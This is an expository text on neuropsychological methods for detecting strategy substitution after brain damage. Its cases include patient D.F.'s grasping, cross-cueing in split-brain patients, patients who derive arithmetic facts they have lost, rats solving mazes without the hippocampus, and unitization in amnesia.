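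The last two rows of the table show that moving or paying attention to the block was not enough. Pointing, which does not require the hand to open to the block's width, did not help, and neither did grasping when the square and the rectangle were equally wide. D.F. was evidently inferring shape from width. Schenk and Milner also accept that better discrimination need not mean better perception, since she may have used cues she was not aware of. Her 75% score therefore gives no reason to think that the damaged cortex is unnecessary for seeing shapes.

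### Schneider and the risk of blocking a movement openly

The general method is to block a suspected cue and see whether performance falls. It goes back at least to 1918, when the psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein described Schneider, a German soldier wounded in the head in the First World War. They reported that he could not see shapes as wholes but read by following the outlines of letters with small movements of his head and hand. When they prevented the movements, he could no longer read. If the report is accurate, his reading depended on the movements and was not evidence of intact shape perception.

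In 2003 the neurologist Georg Goldenberg questioned whether the report was accurate. Later examiners had not found the same condition in Schneider, and Goldenberg suspected that Schneider had learned to behave as Gelb and Goldstein's theory predicted. Schneider need not have been lying, because a cooperative patient can easily pick up what interests the doctors who examine him repeatedly.

This possibility weakens any experiment in which the patient knows what the researcher is blocking. Holding Schneider's head still would have made it obvious to him when he was supposed to fail. The experiment with blocks of equal width is less vulnerable, because D.F. could not see that the widths were equal and so could not have known that her method should stop working. Researchers can also look for errors that the supposed method would produce and that a patient would be unlikely to invent.

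### Does D.F. need touch to grasp?

Schenk later argued that D.F.'s grasping was itself compensation. When she picks up a block, she feels how wide it is, and she may use this to improve her next attempt. She gets no such feedback when she judges width by eye. Schenk (2012), in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF*, tested this with a mirror. D.F. saw the reflection of one of three cylinders and reached behind the mirror, where the experimenter could place a matching cylinder, move it or leave it out. She scaled her grip to the cylinder's width normally when a matching cylinder stood where she saw one, but not when there was no cylinder to grasp.

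According to Whitwell and Buckingham's *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, Schenk holds that touch calibrates the visual cues D.F. uses to guide her hand. Some of his own results are hard to reconcile with this view. In one task, a cylinder of the right width stood behind the mirror, but not where the reflected cylinder appeared to be. D.F. felt its width each time she grasped it, yet she did not scale her grip. In another, a cylinder was present on only some trials, in random order, and D.F. seemed to scale her grip about equally well whether it was there or not. Schenk found that she benefited more than healthy people from this occasional touch, but Whitwell and Buckingham think the difference came mainly from a change in the healthy people's grips.

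Whitwell, Milner and colleagues, in *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, built a similar apparatus and left a cylinder behind the mirror on every trial. In the critical task, the visible cylinder was 3.5, 4.8 or 6 cm wide, while the hidden one was always 4.8 cm, and the researchers did not tell the participants this. D.F. still felt contact at the end of each grasp, but this gave her no information about the width of the cylinder she saw. If she depended on touch to scale her grip, her grip should no longer have varied with the visible width.

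The table shows how many millimeters farther the hand opened for each additional millimeter of object width. A value of zero would mean that the opening did not change with width. In the estimation tasks, people showed the width with their finger and thumb without reaching for the object.

| Task | D.F. | Average of 24 healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cylinder in direct view | 0.52 | 0.60 |
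| Grasping behind the mirror, hidden cylinder matching | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Grasping behind the mirror, hidden cylinder always 4.8 cm | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Grasping Efron blocks | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Estimating the width of cylinders | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Estimating the width of Efron blocks | 0.06 | 0.95 |

D.F. continued to scale her grip when touch was uninformative, and her score fell by about as much as the healthy women's did. Touch did not improve her estimates either. In a separate test, she picked up each Efron block right after estimating its width, and the value was still only 0.08. She did better at estimating cylinders, probably because a wider cylinder is also larger overall, which she can see. Schenk's cylinders had the same weakness, so his comparison of her perception and grasping was less sharp than it would have been with Efron blocks.

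Whitwell and colleagues explain Schenk's main result differently. When there is nothing to touch, people only pretend to grasp, and to do that they rely on what they perceive. D.F. does not perceive the cylinder's shape, so she has nothing to rely on. Earlier experiments support this account. When an experimenter showed her an object, took it away and asked her two seconds later to show how she would have picked it up, she did not scale her grip, although healthy people still did so after 30 seconds. She could, however, show with her hand that an imaginary orange was larger than an imaginary strawberry, so she can pretend to grasp something if she remembers its size. She also still scaled her grip somewhat when she reached for a spot beside an object and touched the table there.

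Schenk's healthy participants also behaved differently when there was no cylinder. Their grip opening increased more steeply with object width, as it does when people estimate size. Blocking a cue may therefore also disturb the normal route. Removing the cylinder took away both the information about its width and the contact that ends every ordinary grasp. Whitwell and colleagues removed the information but kept the contact, which makes theirs the better test of Schenk's claim. As with magnetic stimulation of a brain area, a patient's failure is weaker evidence if healthy people also change how they do the task.

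The reply leaves some questions open. Immediately before the critical task, D.F. had grasped matching cylinders behind the mirror 38 times, counting practice. She may have learned then how far to open her hand and retained some of that learning over the next 27 trials, even though touch was misleading. A longer series, or one that began with the unchanging cylinder, would show whether her grip scaling lasts. Her values were also below the healthy average in every row of the table. Most of the differences in grasping were not statistically significant, but comparing one patient with 24 people will easily miss a moderate deficit. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale found a modest but significant deficit when they combined several earlier studies of D.F. grasping Efron blocks.

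### What D.F.'s case says about the two streams

D.F.'s grasping is therefore good but not normal, and the contrast with her perception is a strong dissociation rather than a classical one. Himmelbach and colleagues found something similar in 2012 by comparing her older scores with those of 20 new healthy participants. She was slightly worse at posting a card through a slot and gripped pebble-shaped objects at somewhat less stable points, but her grip scaling on rectangular blocks was within the normal range.

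Her dorsal stream is also damaged. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* describes damage in her left posterior parietal cortex and thinner cortex around a groove in the parietal lobe in both hemispheres. She reaches inaccurately for things at the edge of her vision, as people with parietal damage often do. But when she grasps objects, scans show strong activity farther forward in the same groove, in an area that is also active when healthy people grasp.

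The evidence better supports the conclusion that recognizing shapes depends on the lateral occipital cortex, while adjusting the hand to an object's width can proceed without it. D.F.'s behavior alone cannot show that the dorsal stream does the adjusting. That claim also rests on the scans and on patients with parietal damage who see objects well but grasp them badly. The interpretation also depends on which ability D.F. retained. Schenk argued in 2006 that she does well whenever a task depends on where something is relative to her hand, and badly when it depends on spatial relations within or between objects, whether or not she has to act. On that view, her lesions impaired one way of representing space and spared another, and perception and action differ because they usually rely on different ones.

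### How one hemisphere can cue the other

Surgeons cut the corpus callosum of split-brain patients to relieve severe epilepsy. *Visual integration across fixation* explains that the right hemisphere receives input from the left half of the visual field and controls the left hand. In the classic experiments, patients could name a picture shown in the right half of the field, because the left hemisphere sees that half and, in most people, controls speech. When the picture was in the left half, they said they had seen nothing but could draw the object with the left hand. Researchers concluded that language depends on the left hemisphere and that, without the corpus callosum, visual information from the right hemisphere cannot reach it.

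Split-brain patients can sometimes pass information from one hemisphere to the other through the body, which researchers call cross-cueing. In 1967, Michael Gazzaniga described flashing a red or green light in the left half of a patient's visual field and asking him to name the color. The first guess was no better than chance. Scores improved when the patient could guess again, because after a wrong guess he would frown, shake his head and change his answer. The right hemisphere had received the color, and hearing the wrong word triggered a frown that the left hemisphere could detect. A patient might also cue himself by looking toward the place where something appeared, turning his head or tensing a muscle.

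An experimenter who allowed second guesses could wrongly conclude that the right hemisphere can talk, or that the corpus callosum isn't needed to name colors. To prevent this, researchers flash a picture for less than about a fifth of a second, since the eyes take roughly that long to start moving toward it. They can also track the patient's gaze, hide the hands from view and count only the first answer. Increasing the number of possible answers helps too, because one frown can distinguish two colors, but identifying one of 64 pictures would take six such yes-or-no signals.

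Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic account in 2017 with a study of two split-brain patients. Both could report, with either hand or in words, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, but they could not compare two pictures shown on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person who sees both halves. *Split-Brain*, a later review, reports that all patients tested so far can accurately detect and locate things across the whole field. It suggests that earlier patients who said they saw nothing may have meant that they could not identify or name the object.

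Volz and colleagues replied in 2018 that cross-cueing could explain these unified responses. Their explanation is plausible for location, because a glance or slight turn of the head toward a flash shows that something appeared and roughly where, but almost nothing about its shape. Cross-cueing would thus let patients locate objects but not compare them, as Pinto and colleagues found. Using many possible positions guards against cross-cueing less well than using many pictures, because the direction of a glance can vary continuously. But the same results could reflect spared function, since pathways below the cortex still connect the hemispheres and each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side.

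Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using detection and location scores unless they also measure the cues. If cross-cueing is responsible, patients should locate flashes less accurately when they answer before their eyes or head could have moved, and more accurately on trials with larger movements toward the flash. If the connections below the cortex are responsible, accuracy should depend much less on movement.

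*Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, DDC, who may be a better subject for such a test. He was very poor at matching two things that appeared on opposite sides of his visual field, though he felt confident in his answers. But he could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to work deliberately, step by step. The researchers propose that healthy people have a fast, automatic route through the splenium, the rear part of the corpus callosum, and a slow, conscious one that remains after surgery. The slow route might lie inside the brain, but working slowly also gives a patient time to cue himself.

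To find out, researchers could ask DDC to do the deliberate task while keeping his eyes, head and hands still and without speaking, even under his breath. A drop in accuracy alone would not establish self-cueing, because the effort of staying still could interfere with any slow, conscious process. He would therefore also need to compare two things on the same side under the same restrictions, which requires no transfer between the hemispheres. If the restrictions made him worse only when the things were on opposite sides, researchers could reasonably conclude that the information had been passing through his body.

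## Patients who lost arithmetic facts and worked out the answers

Most educated adults know by heart that 7 × 8 is 56. Someone who has forgotten this can remember that 7 × 7 is 49 and add another 7. Psychologists call it retrieval when people remember an answer, and derivation when they work it out from other things they know. Both give 56, so a test that counts only correct answers cannot distinguish them. But derivation is often easier to observe than the substitute routes in reading or face matching, because many people say the steps aloud or write them down.

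Working out an answer draws on several kinds of knowledge. Cappelletti, Kopelman and colleagues (2005), in *Dissociations in numerical abilities revealed by progressive cognitive decline in a patient*, distinguish number facts, which people learn by rote, from rules such as "anything times 0 is 0" and from the procedures that schools teach for longer problems. A fourth kind, conceptual knowledge, is an understanding of what the operations do and which laws they obey, such as knowing that 8 × 6 equals 6 × 8, and that 8 × 2 equals 5 × 2 plus 3 × 2. A patient who has lost the facts but kept the concepts can often rebuild the facts.

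### DRC and BE

In 1982, Elizabeth Warrington described DRC, a patient with severe acalculia, a loss of the ability to calculate, after bleeding in his left parietal lobe. He still understood quantities and what adding and multiplying mean. But he was slow and inaccurate even at simple addition, subtraction and multiplication, and he might solve a problem on one trial and miss it on the next. Warrington concluded that he had trouble accessing arithmetic facts but that his knowledge of the operations was intact.

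DRC's inconsistent answers do not show that the facts were still in his memory unless researchers know how he reached them. A patient who has lost a fact should fail to recall it every time, but if he works out the answer afresh on each trial, he will still get it right on some trials and wrong on others.

BE, a patient with aphasia, had a narrower deficit. In *Concepts and Facts in Calculation*, Hittmair-Delazer, Semenza and Denes (1994) report that he could not recall one-digit multiplication and division facts, but worked out the right answers using a wide range of more complex arithmetical knowledge. They argue that this knowledge forms a separate part of long-term memory and, unlike the tables, does not depend on endless repetition. Michael McCloskey and colleagues had reported a similar patient in 1985, and in 1997 Margarete Delazer and Thomas Benke described a patient with the reverse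 pattern, who knew arithmetic facts but had lost the concepts.

### A banker who doubled and added

The fullest record of such derivations comes from IH, a former banker with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and what they stand for. His left temporal lobe had shrunk severely. When Cappelletti and colleagues began testing his arithmetic in 1997, he already struggled greatly to name things, but he could still manage money and compare numbers without error.

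At first IH answered most single-digit multiplication problems from memory, but on 7% of them he used a method of his own. To find 8 × 6, he doubled the 6 to get 12, halved the 8 to get 4, and added four 12s, writing the numbers in a column and reciting them aloud. He used this method then only when both numbers were larger than 5, and he always got the right answer. Between October 1998 and February 1999 he used it on 37% of problems, including easy ones such as 2 × 7, and got 31% of these wrong. He had also begun to count up through a table, finding 5 × 4 by saying 5, 10, 15, 20.

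IH's score would not have revealed this change. He got 84% of the problems right in the second period, compared with 73% of a smaller set in the first. Healthy people averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so his second score was less than one standard deviation below their average.

On longer problems, IH also replaced the method he had learned at school, and he would not go back to it even when the researchers encouraged him to. To multiply 23 by 35, he multiplied 35 by 10, wrote down 350 twice, and added three 35s (105) to get 805. For 19 × 17, he took twenty 17s (340) and subtracted one 17 to get 323. These shortcuts show that he understood how multiplication relates to addition and subtraction, although he could no longer name ordinary objects. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* mentions another patient with semantic dementia who knew few arithmetic facts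 but was outstanding at Sudoku.

### What each extra step costs

Working out an answer takes longer than remembering it and gives a patient more chances to make a mistake. The table uses invented numbers to compare five ways of finding 8 × 6. Every step, including remembering a fact, takes 1.5 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, and one failed step makes the answer wrong.

| Way of finding 8 × 6 | Steps | Time | Chance of a correct answer |
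|---|---|---|---|
| Remember 48 | 1 | 1.5 s | 95% |
| Remember that 8 × 5 is 40, add 8 | 2 | 3 s | 90% |
| Double 6 three times (12, 24, 48) | 3 | 4.5 s | 86% |
| IH's method: double 6, halve 8, add four 12s | 5 | 7.5 s | 77% |
| Start at 6 and add 6 until reaching 48 | 7 | 10.5 s | 70% |

If a typical problem took IH five steps, his 31% error rate would mean that about 7% of his steps went wrong. A researcher would hardly notice such a rate in one-step problems. In 52 longer, many-step multiplication problems from the same period, he made 42 mistakes. He left out part of the procedure or got it wrong in 17 cases, miscalculated an intermediate product in 14, and added up incorrectly in 11.

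A patient's score depends as much on the choice of derivation as on the size of the numbers. A patient who has lost 8 × 6 but remembers 8 × 5 can add one more 8, which is easier than counting up in sixes. Two patients who have lost the same fact may therefore get very different scores, and the one with the better score need not have the smaller lesion or the better memory for tables.

### Recognizing a derived answer

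Cappelletti and colleagues classified an answer as retrieved if IH gave it spontaneously and fairly quickly, and as derived if he reached it by a recognizable method. They took this classification from the study of BE. If a patient silently takes a short step, such as adding 8 to 40, the researcher will count the answer as retrieved, so the 7% and 37% are probably minimum figures. A researcher may also count a remembered answer as derived if the patient goes on to explain how one could get it. This is less likely with IH, because he recited his steps while he was solving the problem. A researcher could check further by looking for slips in the spoken steps that carry over into the answer, since explaining a remembered answer would not change it.

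Researchers need other evidence when the patient cannot speak. In *Compensating arithmetic ability with derived fact strategies in Broca's aphasia*, Puvanendran, Dowker and Demeyere tested RR, a business analyst who had a large left-hemisphere stroke at 31. He could not say his answers and reported having no inner speech. RR got 59 of 64 multiplication-table problems right (92%), but he was quite slow and explained that he used various strategies.

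Slow answers alone do not show that a patient is working them out, because healthy adults also take longer over problems with larger numbers. A better test uses pairs of problems in which the one with larger numbers takes fewer steps. A patient can find 9 × 8 in two steps, by multiplying 10 by 8 and subtracting 8, but needs three additions to find 4 × 7 by counting up in sevens. If the patient answers 9 × 8 faster, the response times match the number of steps.

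Puvanendran and colleagues showed RR and 16 healthy people of similar age a solved problem above each question. In half the trials, the solved problem offered a shortcut. For example, someone who sees that 65 + 19 = 84 can find 75 + 19 by adding 10. In the other half, it did not help. RR was as fast as the healthy people at addition and subtraction when he had a shortcut, but slower at addition, multiplication and division when he did not.

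The multiplication results are hard to interpret because the paper's text and numbers conflict. Puvanendran and colleagues write that RR was faster when the solved problem helped, but the averages they give are 11.8 seconds with help and 8.7 without. The experiment is also better evidence of RR's ability to derive answers than of which facts he had stored. Few people know 75 + 19 by heart, so his success with such problems does not show how he found 7 × 8. His success also does not show that people in general can derive answers without verbal short-term memory. RR could hold only one or two digits in mind, but the problem and the solved example stayed on the screen until he was ready to answer.

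Errors can also be evidence that a patient worked out an answer. If IH answered 36 to 8 × 6, he could have added three 12s instead of four, or confused the problem with 6 × 6 in memory. An answer of 47 would probably come from a slip in adding, because 47 appears in no multiplication table. In the second period, 8 of IH's 39 errors on single-digit multiplication were numbers of this kind, as were 21 of 86 in the third. These errors suggest that he was calculating, but most of his errors were of other kinds.

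Of IH's 39 errors, 21 were on the 35 problems with 0 or 1, which look like the easiest. Doubling and adding help little with 4 × 0, where a person needs to know the rule. So a patient who relies on working out answers may fail where there is nothing to work out. But knowledge of rules may also be impaired independently of facts. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a systematic review, cites a study of people with Alzheimer's disease who still knew multiplication facts but had trouble retrieving rules. Another study in the review found that patients with the disease retrieved facts poorly but could still choose a strategy to suit the problem.

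### Derivation in healthy adults

Healthy adults also use IH's methods, so these were not products of his disease. LeFevre, Bisanz and colleagues (1996), in *Multiple routes to solution of single-digit multiplication problems*, asked undergraduates how they had found each answer. The students reported direct retrieval on about 80% of trials. On the others they applied rules, added repeatedly (2 × 4 as 4 + 4), counted through a series (3 × 5 as 5, 10, 15) or derived the answer from a neighboring fact (6 × 7 as 6 × 6 plus 6). Campbell and Xue (2001), quoted in the newsletter post *Questions and Answers about Multiplication Fact Research*, also found that calculation is a major part of how educated adults do simple arithmetic.

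These figures depend on what people noticed about their own thinking and could describe. Students asked to explain an answer may describe working out a number they simply remembered, or may not notice a quick calculation. Still, the 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the old assumption that adults always look up simple products in memory.

A derived answer is therefore not a sign of brain damage, and the difference between patients and healthy people can be smaller than expected. IH used doubling on 37% of problems while still answering many others from memory, and the students reported methods other than retrieval on about 20%. The best evidence that his disease had changed his arithmetic is that he used doubling five times as often as he had about a year earlier. Most stroke patients have no such earlier record, so a researcher often cannot tell whether someone who works out 7 × 8 used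 to remember it or always worked it out.

### Where the facts are

Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen hold that people retrieve multiplication facts as memorized phrases, using language areas of the left hemisphere, and solve subtraction problems by manipulating quantities. In 2003 Dehaene and colleagues linked verbal retrieval to the left angular gyrus, at the back of the lower parietal lobe, and quantities to the intraparietal sulcus, a groove higher up. Several patients fit this proposal because they are bad at multiplication but good at subtraction. In *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe*, Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues describe a woman whose lesion around the language areas of the left hemisphere severely impaired every task that involved numbers in verbal form.

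Substitution could also explain why some patients seem to lose only multiplication. Anyone can find 9 − 6 by counting three steps, but deriving 8 × 6 usually takes longer. If a lesion destroyed the stored facts for both operations, the patient might still subtract well and appear to have lost only multiplication. The two tasks would then differ in how easily the patient can replace what is missing, as in Chater's example of writing on a blackboard and picking fruit. *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury* notes that schools teach multiplication by rote more than other operations, so multiplication may also depend more on stored facts. IH's addition was nearly perfect, but when he did make a mistake he came close, answering 17 to 9 + 6, the kind of mistake one expects from counting.

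Natasja van Harskamp and Lisa Cipolotti described a patient, FS, who had trouble with addition but not with multiplication or subtraction. Ease of substitution cannot explain this pattern, because addition answers are no harder to work out than multiplication answers. FS is therefore better evidence for separate components than the many patients who have lost only multiplication. The case is also evidence against Dehaene and Cohen's division of the operations, which does not predict a loss of addition alone.

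The claim about the angular gyrus has exceptions. The patient in *Does the left inferior parietal lobule contribute to multiplication facts?* lost multiplication and division facts after damage mainly to the left temporal lobe, with the angular gyrus and the neighboring supramarginal gyrus spared. An earlier patient had lesions in those two areas but no impairment in multiplication. The second case is weaker evidence against the claim unless the researchers know how the patient found the answers. RR's stroke also damaged both areas, and by his own account he relied largely on strategies to score 92% on the tables.

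Damage to connections could explain the first case. Smaczny, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic fact retrieval deficits in chronic stroke*, cite their earlier finding that soon after a stroke, patients do badly at multiplication when the damage interrupts connections in a left-hemisphere network around the angular gyrus and the middle temporal gyrus. A temporal lesion could disconnect an intact angular gyrus, as surgery disconnected C.Z.'s word form area. DRC's parietal bleed and IH's shrunken temporal lobe also fit such a network, though neither case can show which connection matters.

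Imaging, like test scores, cannot easily separate retrieval from calculation, because some volunteers who are asked for 6 × 7 in a scanner will compute 6 × 6 + 6. In *Cortical activation during retrieval of arithmetical facts and actual calculation*, Kazui, Kitagaki and Mori (2000) avoided much of this problem by having people recite the multiplication table in their heads and comparing this with repeated subtraction. Recitation makes retrieval more certain but also involves more silent speech, so activity in language areas may not reflect the retrieval of arithmetic facts in particular.

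Hugues Duffau and colleagues used electrical stimulation in 2002 to map areas involved in multiplication and subtraction in a patient with a tumor in the left parietal lobe. Locating arithmetic facts this way requires a short time limit. Otherwise the patient may work out 8 × 6 while the current is on, and the surgeon will conclude that the site is not involved in recalling the answer.

Time since the stroke also matters. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* found that patients who did worse on arithmetic facts than on other stored knowledge were also worse at calculation procedures, and suggested that they could not work out the answers instead. Smaczny and colleagues studied 92 people with lasting effects of a left-hemisphere stroke to find out which damage keeps multiplication from recovering. A patient who still fails at multiplication long after the stroke may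 have lost the facts, the ability to relearn them and the ability to work them out. The damage these patients share could therefore be in the areas for calculation, while patients like BE, who lost the facts but can calculate, would count as recovered.

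## Maze and memory tasks solved without the hippocampus

In animal experiments, researchers can choose both the lesion and the training, and can give the same training to animals without the lesion. Neuropsychologists who study stroke patients cannot choose where the damage is, and they seldom know how a patient did a task beforehand. Many animal experiments damage the hippocampus, a curved structure deep inside each temporal lobe, or the fornix, a bundle of fibers that connects the hippocampus to other areas. Rats with either kind of damage usually have trouble learning where something is. But some reach the right place about as quickly as healthy rats, and researchers then have to work out what those rats learned.

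### A hidden platform and a constant start

In the water maze, which Richard Morris introduced in the early 1980s, a rat swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. The platform stays in one place, and the rat has to find it using visible landmarks in the room, such as a window or a lamp. Researchers time the escape and usually start the rat from a different point on the pool's edge on each trial. Intact rats soon learn where the platform is, but rats with hippocampal damage do badly. Morris and colleagues published this result in 1982, and *Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking* reproduces it in a computer model.

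The varied starts matter because a rat that always starts from the same edge can succeed in several ways. Suppose the rat starts at the south edge, facing the center, and the platform is in the northeast. The rat could learn to swim forward and to the right, to head for a lamp beyond the platform, or to locate the platform relative to several objects in the room, and all three methods are equally fast. If the experimenter then starts the rat at the north edge, swimming forward and to the right takes it to the southwest, and heading for the lamp takes it along a new line that may miss the platform. Only the third method still leads straight there. This is a transfer test, in which the researcher changes the conditions after training to find out what the animal learned.

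In *Hippocampal representation in place learning*, Eichenbaum, Stewart and Morris (1990) trained rats to find a platform in a pool under conditions that let them link it with one particular route. Rats with a cut fornix learned the task rapidly, though they took slightly longer than normal rats to reach their best times. After that they occasionally just missed the platform, but on most trials they escaped as normal rats did. When the researchers changed the starting position or the cues around the pool, the normal rats could use what they had learned, but the rats with a cut fornix could not. The escape times from training alone would have led a researcher to conclude that learning a place does not require the fornix.

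### A different strategy or an inflexible memory

Eichenbaum and colleagues' other tests showed that both the normal rats and the rats with a cut fornix were relying on several distant cues. The rats with a cut fornix were therefore not simply repeating a series of movements. For this reason, Eichenbaum and colleagues do not conclude that the normal rats had learned a place and the others only a path.

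One could object that these rats had not substituted one strategy for another, and that the lesion only prevented them from using a surviving memory of the place in a new situation. Eichenbaum and colleagues largely accept this description, but they argue that the hippocampal system is not specialized for places. On their account, damage to it causes trouble when a task encourages an animal to learn how several cues relate to one another, and the animal can use what it has learned only when the original experience is repeated. The damage spares basic procedures, such as swimming to a platform.

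This answer protects the claim about localization but only partly meets the objection. A rat might have an inflexible memory of the platform's position, or it might have learned which way to swim given how the room looks from its starting position. In either case, it would use several distant cues and fail from a new start. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could train the rats from a second starting position and then a third. A rat that remembers the platform's position should learn each new route faster than the last, while a rat that has learned only which way to swim from one view should have to learn each route almost from scratch.

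Another experiment suggests that some memory of place can survive damage to the fornix and neighboring fibers. Researchers trained rats with this damage to swim to a visible platform, then removed the platform. The rats swam to where it had been, paused and searched there, evidently expecting to find it. They still could not learn new places.

Some of the good performance after fornix damage may also depend on what remains of the hippocampal system, since cutting the fornix leaves the hippocampus and some of its other connections in place. According to *Hippocampal development and the dissociation of cognitive-spatial mapping from motor performance*, early studies that cut the fornix found only modest impairments in the water maze, while destroying the hippocampus caused severe ones. A later study found that only a complete cut of the fornix abolished both learning and remembering the way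 to a hidden platform.

### Recovery with long training

Morris and three colleagues reported in 1990 that rats with hippocampal damage could learn to find a hidden platform if they had much more training than usual. Other researchers found that rats with fornix damage at first took indirect routes and did not search near the platform, but eventually swam directly to it.

Varying the starting position makes it harder for a rat to succeed by learning a path, but does not rule it out. If the experimenter always uses the same four starts, the rat can learn four paths. Learning four paths would take longer than learning one position relative to the room, which would explain why rats with hippocampal damage need extra training. Alternatively, a weakened memory for places may improve with practice. Either explanation could account for the extra trials, but testing the rats from a start they have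 never used would help to distinguish them.

In some versions of the task, rats with hippocampal damage find the platform faster than intact rats. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes an experiment in which researchers put a landmark in the pool at a fixed distance and direction from the platform, and moved both to a new position every four trials. On the first trial after a move, the damaged rats were faster because the intact rats lingered where the platform had been before. But the damaged rats improved little over the next three trials. They learned the platform's position relative to the landmark across sessions, but did not learn its new place in the pool after each move. Averaging over all the trials would obscure this difference between the first trial and the fourth.

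*Complementary Roles of the Hippocampus and the Dorsomedial Striatum* reports a less successful adaptation in a water-filled maze with several alleys. Fourteen mice with damage to the upper part of the hippocampus took the direct path less often than 15 control mice, and their swim paths showed that they had learned a serial strategy instead.

### Two solutions in the same rat

Long before they studied the hippocampus, psychologists debated what rats learn in a maze. In the 1940s, Edward Tolman believed that rats learn the maze's layout, while followers of Clark Hull believed that they learn responses to stimuli, such as turning right at a junction. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes how Tolman's group tested the two views in a cross-shaped maze. Some rats had to go to the same arm from opposite starts (place learning), and others had to make the same turn from opposite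 starts (response learning). The first group learned much faster. Later experiments showed that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on how long the animals train, what they can see from the maze and how aroused they are.

Hugh Blodgett and a colleague then devised a version that rats can solve either way. The rat always starts from the same arm and finds food in the same arm, so its behavior during training is the same whichever solution it uses. The experimenter then runs a probe trial to tell which one it learned. In the modern form, the rat starts from the opposite arm. If it goes to the arm where the food was, it learned the place, and if it makes its usual turn and ends up in the other arm, it learned the response.

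Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine*, trained rats in this maze four times a day for 14 days, with probe trials on days 8 and 16. Three minutes before each probe, they injected either saline or lidocaine, an anesthetic that temporarily silences neurons, into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus on both sides of the brain. The caudate nucleus is part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex.

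| Injection before the probe | Choice on day 8 | Choice on day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Place | Response |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Response |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

The rats that received saline went to the place where they had found food on day 8 but made their usual turn on day 16, so intact rats shifted from one solution to the other with practice. When Packard and McGaugh silenced the caudate nucleus on day 16, the rats went to the place again. They could not have learned it in the three minutes after the injection, so the hippocampal solution had remained available but unused while the caudate nucleus guided their behavior.

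Silencing the hippocampus on day 16 did not change the rats' choices. The rats with a silenced caudate nucleus show that the hippocampus still stored something useful about the maze, though a researcher who had only the first group might conclude otherwise. The rats with a silenced caudate nucleus fell back on a substitute strategy and did better on this probe than the intact rats, whose habit took them to the wrong arm. The intact rats' shift to that habit was not strategy substitution, because nothing had failed.

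Substitution also depended on timing. Rats without a working hippocampus on day 8 showed no preference between the place and the turn, presumably because they had not yet learned the turn well enough to rely on it. One probe per rat is too few to tell whether every rat chose at random or some had already learned the turn while others still went to the place. Either way, the same injection had a clear effect after one week of training and none after two, so a lesion study that tested at only one of these times would give a misleading picture of what the hippocampus does.

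Packard (1999), in *Glutamate infused posttraining into the hippocampus or caudate-putamen*, biased rats toward one solution in the same kind of maze by injecting glutamate, which excites neurons, after training. Injections into the hippocampus strengthened place learning, and injections into the caudate region strengthened response learning. This supports the division of labor by a different method, since the injections strengthened each area's contribution instead of silencing the area.

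### Learning pairs by fusing them

People with damage to both hippocampi usually have amnesia. Catherine Myers and her colleagues (2002) write that people with the classic syndrome have severe difficulty forming new memories of facts and events but can still learn procedures and habits. Memories from before the injury often survive.

Researchers have used a task called transverse patterning to test what such patients can still learn. The person sees two of three items at a time and has to choose the winner. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. The person has to learn which item wins in each pair, because giving each item its own value would require A to be higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

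Rickard and Grafman (1998) gave this task to four amnesic patients, along with a control task that did not require this kind of learning about pairs. The patients learned the control task but failed transverse patterning even after extensive practice, while healthy people easily learned both. Reed and Squire (1999) objected that amnesic patients have trouble with choices between two items in general, of which transverse patterning is only a special case. Rickard, Verfaellie and Grafman replied in *Transverse Patterning and Human Amnesia* (2006) that human and animal results generally support a selective impairment on at least some tasks of this kind. Patients do well if they learned the relations before their injury, which suggests that they can still use the relations but have trouble learning them.

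Ryan, Moses and colleagues (2013), in *Intact Learning of New Relations in Amnesia as Achieved through Unitization*, describe an amnesic patient, D.A., who learned new relations normally and still knew them a month later. He used a method he had found himself, unitization, which fuses the two items of a pair into one. For instance, someone learning that a bell beats a candle might imagine the bell coming down over the flame and putting it out, a single event that shows which object wins. D.A. learned the relations only when he used this method, so his normal score is not evidence that people can learn arbitrary relations between separate items without the hippocampus.

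D'Angelo, Kacollja and colleagues (2015), in *Unitization supports lasting performance and generalization on a relational memory task*, taught the method to another patient, N.C., whose amnesia was developmental and whose damage was largely confined to the hippocampus and connected areas. N.C. failed the standard versions of the task but succeeded with unitization, retained what he had learned over long delays and applied the method to new items. But two patients in the study by Ryan and colleagues, K.C. and R.F.R., did not benefit from unitization. Neither did a later patient, H.C., who kept to the rules of rock, paper, scissors even when the researchers offered unitization.

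N.C.'s success with new items also shows that a transfer test does not always expose a substitute strategy. The rats with a cut fornix failed when the starting point changed because their learning was tied to the training conditions, whereas N.C. had learned a technique that he could apply to any pair of objects. A better test would change how he had to use the pairs. For example, researchers could show him one item alone and ask which item it beats, which should be hard if he stores each pair as a single event and needs both items to recognize it.

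Amnesic patients can also remember pairs of words by learning each pair as a single compound. *Unitization modulates recognition of within‐domain and cross‐domain associations* describes an experiment by Quamme, Yonelinas and Norman with unrelated pairs such as "cloud" and "lawn". Some pairs came with a definition that made them a compound, such as "a garden used for sky gazing", and others filled two gaps in a sentence. Patients with hippocampal damage struggled to remember the pairs from sentences, but their memory for the compounds was relatively intact.

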